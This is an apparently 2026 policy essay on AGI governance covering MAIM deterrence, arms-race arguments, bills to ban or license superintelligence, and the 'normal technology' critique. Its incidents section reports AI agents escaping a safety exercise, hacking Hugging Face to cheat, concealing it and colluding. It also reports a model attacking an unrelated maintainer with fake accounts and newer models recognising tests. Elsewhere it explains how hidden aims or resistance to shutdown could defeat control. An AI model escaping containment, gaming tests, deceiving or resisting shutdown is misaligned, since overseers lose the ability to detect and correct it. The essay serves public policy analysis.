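*Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and proposes a way for rival states to restrain each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published it in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 2021 commission that thought AGI was decades away. Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. All three reject a hands-off policy, a voluntary halt and the USCC's proposed Manhattan Project.

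The strategy has three parts. Deterrence would stop any state from using AI to dominate the others. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, mainly by tracking advanced chips the way governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identified each buyer, and the chips themselves could report which country they were in. Competitiveness covers more ordinary sources of national strength, such as manufacturing drones and producing AI chips domestically in case China attacks Taiwan.

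*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the term AGI "not very useful" because AI can be brilliant at one task and hopeless at the next. It proposes watching for three abilities instead: expert virology, sophisticated hacking and fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Schmidt, two of its authors, nevertheless helped write a detailed definition of AGI later in 2025.

#### The logic of mutual sabotage

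The deterrence part, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), has attracted most of the attention. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state that fully automates its AI research, using 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, the state would make a decade of progress in a year. It might then gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they have good reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that expects them to do so has little reason to begin.

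The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, a state must act before any harm has occurred, based on its judgement of where a rival's research is heading, rather than retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. MAIM can work only if states can make that judgement reliably and act on it without starting a war.

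#### A red line both sides can see

The start of fully automated AI research is the obvious red line, but no single event marks it. AI already leads part of this work, and a rival would have to rely on the companies' own estimates of that share and decide whether 50% or 90% justified an attack.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND soon after the paper appeared, doubted that states could agree on such a line or recognise when a rival had crossed it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a ban on superintelligence, thought states would have to draw the line earlier, because events might move too fast once research was fully automated.

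A defender could reply that vague lines have deterred people before, since NATO never specified exactly which Soviet actions would bring a nuclear response. But a gradual change in how a company does its research is much harder to recognize than a Soviet army crossing the German border.

#### Detection

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies is easy and that one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging software Slack may be enough. Satellites can find large data centres, but automated AI research is harder to detect because it may look much like ordinary training from outside. Inspectors, or AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, might one day check what runs inside.

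Spying also works only if the laboratories are not too secure. *Superintelligence Strategy* seems to accept this, because it recommends protecting models against well-financed terrorists but not against the top-priority operations of the strongest states. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to withstand those operations too, and American policy also aims to keep foreign governments out. The two strategies conflict here, because a state that hides its research well enough to win a race cannot also reassure its rivals that it isn't racing.

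#### A threat that would work

The authors list increasingly severe ways to stop an AI project. Spies could study it first, and saboteurs could then secretly spoil its training. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power systems, strike the data centre with missiles, or threaten other targets. They doubt that anyone could guard against all of these. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

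One successful attack might not stop an AI project. The Stuxnet worm, the main precedent cited for the strategy, damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but only delayed the programme. A company that lost a data centre could keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume. Still, a delay might be enough, because the standoff is meant to be temporary. It would give states time to agree on inspections and eventually to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

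The threat also has to be believable. A government would probably risk war over a data centre only if its leaders thought superintelligence was close, and Xi's public statements give little sign that he thinks so.

#### Limits on escalation

The strategy requires that no conflict escalate beyond damage to data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make clear in advance what each level of sabotage means, and put large data centres far from cities. They deny recommending attacks and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence.

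Secrecy makes escalation harder to limit. The results of training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which proponents of sabotage see as useful cover. But a government that suspects sabotage after every failure may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because the victim may blame its own engineers. The new U.S.-China channel for AI incidents might help, despite its vague rules.

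Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in a 2025 article, "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option". Deterrence may well be better than an open race or a treaty that nobody can verify. But the lack of a red line is a serious problem because the other conditions depend on it. Spies need to know what to look for, and a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it.

### The Manhattan Trap

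The best-known objection to the strong claim is "The Manhattan Trap", an early 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. They accept that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage, assume that governments understand this, and argue that a race to build it would therefore be self-defeating. Katzke also contributed to the draft of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

If an American victory in the AGI race would leave China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. The United States could promise to be generous afterwards, but nothing would force it to keep its word. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon identified this problem as a cause of war. He later contributed to a RAND collection on AGI by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

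A close race would also leave little time for safety work, so the winner might lose control of what it had built. If the winner kept control, a few people would hold more power than any constitution was designed to restrain. These dangers all grow with the size of the advantage that superintelligence provides.

Supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced. The two situations differ in how a state ranks the possible outcomes:

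| A state's preference | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races alone | Neither side races |
| Second | Neither side races | It races alone |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Only the rival races | Only the rival races |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would break a treaty even if it knew the other side was complying. In a trust dilemma, it would comply as long as it was confident that the other side was too, so inspection is much more valuable.

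Aschenbrenner's case against treaties is the natural reply. If a few months of secret work could bring a decisive advantage, inspectors might discover cheating too late. Cheating would tempt leaders less if they expected to lose control of what they built, since they would then gain nothing from it. Many supporters of a race are fairly confident that AGI can be controlled, and that confidence may divide them from Katzke and Futerman more than their views of China do.

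Katzke and Futerman's assumptions exclude the possibility that AGI would bring large but gradual gains. In that case, the leading country would benefit without giving its rivals such a strong reason for war. The competition would resemble the long rivalry over jet engines or chips. It would justify spending on AI, but not a wartime programme to reach a single goal first.

### Changes of view since 2025

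The USCC has since shifted its emphasis to other priorities, which in 2025 included a quantum technology initiative and tighter export controls on AI chips (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). In *Two Loops*, a commission staff paper from March 2026, Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but questioned the bet behind it. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Luong thought that ever-larger models were bringing diminishing returns, and that China might take the lead another way, by releasing cheap, open models and collecting data from the factories and robots that use them.

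American models have progressed rapidly since March, which weighs against Luong's first point. The second point is harder to dismiss because a better American model would not by itself supply data from Chinese factories.

By August, Kuiken, now the commission's vice chair, was promoting a national data strategy, which he called the most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Reuters. The commission's annual report followed on 18 November with 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as its main concerns. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes turning data into "assets and ammunition" among its topics. The commission does not appear to have withdrawn its 2024 proposal, but this work suits a long competition better than a rush to achieve one breakthrough.

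Schmidt had already moved in the same direction in August 2025, when he and Selina Xu warned in a New York Times article that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind China in using existing AI. Wang instead joined Meta that summer to lead its new superintelligence laboratory. A few months earlier, he and his co-authors had described such corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects".

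Mitre and Predd have had less to revise, because their argument never depended on when AGI would arrive or on a race to build it. They argued more recently that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and armed forces whether or not a company has reached AGI.

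## The case for banning or licensing superintelligence

A race to build AGI or superintelligence makes sense only if the winner would control what it built. Some people doubt that it would, and want governments to ban superintelligence or require developers to get approval before releasing powerful systems. They argue that some future systems may escape human control, and that nobody can yet show that a particular system won't.

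### Why control might fail

Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding the answers they like, and then test how it behaves. The model may end up with a slightly different aim from the one they intended, and tests will not reveal this if both aims produce the same behaviour while people are watching. A capable system would also have a reason to resist shutdown, whatever its aim, because it could achieve nothing once it was off. People can usually step in when today's models misbehave, but they might not be able to stop a system far better than they are at hacking, planning and persuasion.

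All this is possible rather than certain, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show a regulator that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. American AI developers have no equivalent duty, and the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham implies that they could not yet meet one. Supporters of a ban conclude that developers should stop until they can show that their systems are safe enough.

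Some supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence would threaten national sovereignty. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a supporter of a proposed British ban who said superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". If so, it would matter little whether American or Chinese engineers had built it, because neither government would control it.

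Daniel Castro, who heads a technology policy think tank, replied in an ITIF statement (2026) that AI's benefits are already tangible while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". The risks are speculative in the sense that nobody has a superintelligence to test. But two officials who agree about every experiment so far could still want opposite laws if one put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at one in a thousand and the other at one in five.

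### The incidents of summer 2026

Supporters can now cite actual incidents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice and that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking other companies.

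The OpenAI agents were cheating on a test, which is much less serious than trying to overthrow anyone. The delay is more worrying, because a company cannot stop a system that it does not know has escaped.

The UK AI Security Institute has studied another July incident in more depth. It was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and had its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

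The institute then replayed the scenario with changes, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet the model often said such an attack would be harmful when researchers asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test.

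The incident does not show that Claude Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, with its safeguards on. The testers had given the model internet access, so it did not break out of anything, and the replays give no reason to think it was seeking power or its own survival. It is also not a superintelligence, and people found out what it had done.

The replays are harder to dismiss. A regulator who had asked the model about its values would have heard the right answers and learned little about what it would do. Newer models have done better, which is encouraging, but some may have behaved well only because they recognised a test. These findings are fairly strong evidence that developers and governments cannot yet verify how a model will act, but much weaker evidence that a more powerful model would escape permanently.

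### Ban or licence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama; and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist.

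Supporters of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026). Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Others want the technology licensed rather than banned. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. Cappelletti reports that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all called for more government oversight this year. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders unveiled the bill. These calls don't amount to support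 for a ban, because a company can want rules for its industry and still intend to build the superintelligence that the Statement's signatories want to prohibit.

The two positions are similar in form, because the Statement's ban would end once its conditions were met, much like a licence that nobody can obtain yet. They differ over what should happen while the science is unsettled. A licensing body could approve a system that passed its tests and accept some remaining risk. Supporters of a ban reply that passing means little if the system may have recognised the test, and the British replays give some support to this objection. Licensing still has an advantage, since officials would see each new generation of models before its release and could learn what goes wrong.

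### How the Sanders-Casar bill would work

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled its text on 23 September. It combines a ban with a licence:

1. Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill's definition also takes in any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
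2. The bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". As Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, these include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions.
3. Work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
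4. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before public release.
5. The department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would punish individuals who break it with up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forcing a firm to dissolve. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and oversee both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

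The bill is named for its ban on superintelligence, but its other provisions would have more effect at first. Its threshold for superintelligence is low enough to cover AGI, and a company could argue for years about whether its model met that threshold. The precursor ban could apply immediately. Claude Mythos 5 deceived people in the British test, and models have shown some ability to deceive in many laboratory experiments. A strict regulator could therefore find a tendency to deceive in most leading systems, while a lenient one might ask only whether the developer had trained it out.

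The pause is blunter still, because it would stop work on models above a compute threshold that American laboratories passed several years ago. The EU uses the same threshold but only regulates the models above it. The end date is also vague, because it depends on setting up an AI department. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies, while an AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them and writing weak rules.

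Sanders and Casar argue that the pause would only hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing systems they could not make safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Under those promises, each company judges for itself when to stop. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that relying on an industry's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

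Sanders's earlier bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop companies from building data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 March. The September bill is better targeted because it restricts the most powerful models without restricting ordinary computing.

### Two milder bills

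Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

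The tests would be classified and would include attempts by expert teams to defeat a model's safeguards. They would check for loss of control, deception of operators and the risk that an adversary could turn the model into a weapon. Each developer would get a formal report on its model. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated could still release a model that did badly. The bill therefore does not create a licensing system, but it is stricter than Executive Order 14409, under which companies can decline to show their models to the government.

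The bill is best understood as a way of gathering evidence for a licence. The Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days, and update the plan every year until the programme expired after seven years. The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Hawley called the bill "pretty modest". That fairly describes its immediate effects, but few senators of either party have included nationalising AI in a bill.

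The third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with systems already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office.

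The Next Web lists the grounds for such an order: a model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, hiding an ability from its monitors, resisting shutdown, killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. Tests in controlled conditions are exempt, which is sensible because testers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. But OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test, so the bill would work better if it stated clearly that the exemption ends when the system gets out.

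| | Sanders-Casar | Hawley-Blumenthal | Lieu-Moran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Superintelligence, precursor traits, and models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Firms earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and models trained with at least $100 million of computing |
| Before release | Federal approval | Compulsory testing, with no pass mark | A working means of shutdown |
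| Power to stop a system | Yes, including destroying it | No, if the developer cooperates | Yes, by order of Homeland Security |
| Main penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day for having no switch, and $20 million for defying an order |
| Status | Unveiled 23 September 2026, then without a bill number | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |

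A shutdown duty is the easiest of these to defend, because even people who think AGI is decades away would want an off switch. It would have done little in the OpenAI case until the company noticed the breach. It also wouldn't let a developer shut down copies of a model that other people hold, which is a problem for any developer that publishes its weights.

None of the three bills is law. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* recorded no floor debate on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and Cappelletti gives the Sanders-Casar bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on far smaller measures. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

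### Whether a ban would hand the lead to China

Castro mainly objects that China will keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stops. ITIF argues that a ban would then give Beijing "a strategic advantage" while doing nothing to remove the danger. President Trump takes much the same view. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", though he was using the term as his new name for all AI.

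Supporters reply that nobody benefits from winning a race to an uncontrollable machine. That answers the objection only for superintelligence itself. The pause would also stop work on models that are very good at programming, science and cyber defence, which people can control fairly well and which have obvious military value. If Chinese laboratories kept improving such models for two years while American ones waited for a department to be staffed, the United States would lose a real military advantage.

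Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI will require cooperation with China, and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan kept American missiles while he negotiated, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would start the pause at once and then require officials to seek agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international deal.

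Several advocates of AI safety have similar reservations. They share the sponsors' fear of superintelligence but would make American restraint depend on China's. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also asked for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

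This order of events seems to suit the pause better than the ban. If no American company was about to build superintelligence, the United States would give up little by forbidding it now, and it would then be easier to ask China to do the same. A halt on everything above 10²⁵ operations would mean giving up a great deal from the first day, so it makes more sense as part of a bargain.

### Whether anyone could check a treaty

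The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

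Inspectors would mostly monitor chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors that only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, and would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site. As a last resort, members could use force against a project that broke the rules, which is similar to the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten even without a treaty.

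The draft considers smaller first steps, such as building the means to stop AI research without using them yet. It rejects them on the grounds that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not get much clearer before it is too late. Few governments share that judgement, and Scher concedes that the political will does not exist.

Under the agreement, the United States would also give up its lead, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. Scher acknowledges that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with fewer chips, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected ordinary businesses and universities. The ban on research would be even harder to enforce, because the description of a new training method can fit in a notebook.

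Reagan's 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles supports both sides. It let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, which many people had thought neither country would accept, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. But it collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty forbade. A treaty on chips could probably catch the kind of large, hurried project that a race would produce. It would be much less likely to catch a small team with an efficient method, and nobody knows how soon such a team could build superintelligence.

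### Military programmes

A ban on superintelligence that exempted the military would leave out the people with the strongest motive to develop it. The sponsors' summary of the Sanders-Casar bill says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence and mentions no exemption for defence. The bill may still not bind the Pentagon, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress says otherwise. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers systems meant for interstate or foreign commerce, so it probably would not cover a model that the Pentagon built for its own use. Foushee's amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill applies directly to the Pentagon, forbidding it to spend money on systems that threaten human control.

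Congress could close the American gap by adding a sentence that named federal agencies, but it could not bind a foreign army. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history for almost two decades. An AI treaty that tracked every large stock of chips would make cheating harder, but only if inspectors could enter military sites, which armed forces have always resisted.

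Supporters can answer that the Soviet generals expected to control their anthrax weapons, whereas nobody would be able to control a superintelligence. A general who believed this would have no military reason to build one in secret, so a treaty would need less policing if governments came to accept the argument. But a general might instead decide that foreign scientists had exaggerated the danger to keep his country behind.

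## The case against separate rules for AGI

Many people who want governments to take AI seriously still oppose rules written specifically for AGI. Some expect AI to change institutions over decades, with no single moment that would call for a new set of rules. Others object to the term because it lumps together largely unrelated abilities. Several officials in the Trump administration accept that very powerful AI is close, but say fixed rules would soon be out of date or would slow American companies down. A more practical complaint from defence is that planning for AGI may take staff and money away from testing the systems troops already use.

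### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the later steps, in which companies must turn the method into products, people must decide to use them, and organisations must change how they work. These later steps are rarely sudden, even when the invention is. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs before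 they gained much from it.

The delay tends to be longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a program to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep hospitals, banks and regulators cautious.

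They also distinguish a system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do, from its power to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give it, and they can restrict its access, monitor its actions, make those actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. A system can therefore become more capable without becoming harder to control.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), a follow-up essay, applies this reasoning directly to AGI. It predicts that AGI will have no clear moment of success and no immediate effect, unlike the first atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which affected the war within weeks. A laboratory cannot test whether a system outperforms people at most jobs, because the answer depends partly on what society lets the system do. For example, an AI might know more than any medical researcher and still be unable to do a researcher's job, since nobody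 should let it run large experiments on patients by itself. By this argument, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give officials no reason to do anything new.

Narayanan and Kapoor support rules for particular uses, such as the automatic trading halts that American regulators introduced after a sudden stock market crash in 2010. As the legal review Jotwell points out, their objections do not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. They mainly oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licensing powerful models and banning the release of model weights. They think this would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that one flaw or theft could affect everyone. They would rather build resilience, or society's ability to absorb harm, for example by fixing software flaws and checking who orders dangerous biological materials.

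Both essays explicitly leave out military AI, which is a large gap in the argument for security policy. Armed forces are often slow to adopt new technology in peacetime, and the June 2026 memorandum exists partly because the White House thought security agencies were too slow with AI. But war can change that quickly, so evidence from hospitals and factories gives a defence planner only limited reassurance. Ukraine's army relied heavily on hobby drones in 2022, and two years later the country was making more than a million drones a year.

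### How the argument fared in 2026

The economic half of the argument has held up well. The journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects the argument's claims about safety, accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's effect on jobs so far looked like that of an ordinary general-purpose technology. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk from November, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel said people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

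The models' own progress is harder to interpret. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. The researchers still counted the experiment among the "mounting evidence" that agents can work nearly alone for very long periods on some tasks.

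This doesn't contradict the theory, which always allowed for fast invention. But a theory that fits any new model is hard to test. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled Narayanan saying that he would change his mind significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell assistants that send email and shop for their users, so whether that has happened depends on how often an assistant can fail and still count as working.

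The security half of the argument has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, not its development. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, before any customer had adopted them. They also wrote that a system must prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones. That describes how a careful organisation grants permission, but the agents acted without it. The slow spread of AI through the economy did not protect against the breach, though better monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have caught it earlier.

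In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to Thompson for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede a similar point about criminals, who can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They have some good evidence that it does. Automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws for years, and these tools became mainly defensive because companies could use them on their own systems first. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition may be rough.

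Narayanan made a broader qualification in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. He said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that keeps improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. He still presented AI as a normal technology in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

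Burnham fears self-improving AI most, and *Superintelligence Strategy* treats it as the greatest danger, so Narayanan disagrees with them less than the word "normal" suggests. Kapoor had already found some agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor co-wrote, says both sides agree that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until "strong" AGI arrives. They differ mainly on how likely strong AGI is and how soon it might arrive.

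### A bundle of unlike abilities

A separate objection would apply even if AI progress were very fast. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) addresses scientists, but governments also fall into several of the six "traps" it describes.

The term AGI can create an illusion of consensus. Thirteen Pentagon officials could agree to prepare for AGI while some of them pictured a tireless office worker and others a machine that could run a war. It is also a mistake to treat a definition as purely technical when it contains a political choice. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A defence ministry that borrowed this definition would watch office automation closely but might overlook a system that was superb at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

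They call a third trap "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. A developer who describes a system as general can put off deciding what it is for, but someone has to decide later, when doing so usually takes more work. Researchers also mean different things by "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its performance on material it did not see in training. Generality creates a practical problem for military testers, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for every environment has no standard conditions.

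Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of a single vague one. The legal equivalent would be separate rules for each danger, such as hacking, help with weapons and loss of control. The hacking test in Executive Order 14409 is an example of this approach.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, takes the prospect of extremely powerful AI much more seriously than most critics of the term "AGI", but she now also wants to retire the term. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From a distance, the fuzziness did little harm because everyone could see the general direction. The best systems of 2026 are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions of AGI but fall far short of others. Toner suggests naming the event that matters instead, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

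Companies have run into the same difficulty. According to natlikethat's personal newsletter, *Why there is no AGI*, a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had let OpenAI's board end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In April 2026, the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032.

The critique's advice to scientists has held up only partly over the past year. The general-purpose models that companies built in pursuit of AGI now write software, find security flaws and solve famous problems in mathematics, so it is harder to call generality an unproductive goal. The critique's advice to lawmakers has held up better. Congress kept the term AGI in Section 1535 but did not define it, and the White House has made policy without relying on the term.

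Rules that cover one ability at a time can miss what several abilities make possible together. An agent that is only fairly good at hacking, persuasion and making money might pass a separate test of each, but still be able to combine them to rent servers and keep itself running without its developer's knowledge. Regulators could address this by also testing how well a system pursues a long task on its own, which would not require them to define AGI.

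### Rules that soon go out of date

The Trump administration's objection is mostly about speed. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and base regulations on it that had unintended consequences.

Compute thresholds such as the one in Foushee's amendment support Kupor's argument, because a number that seems sensible when a committee writes it may be far too low by the time the law takes effect.

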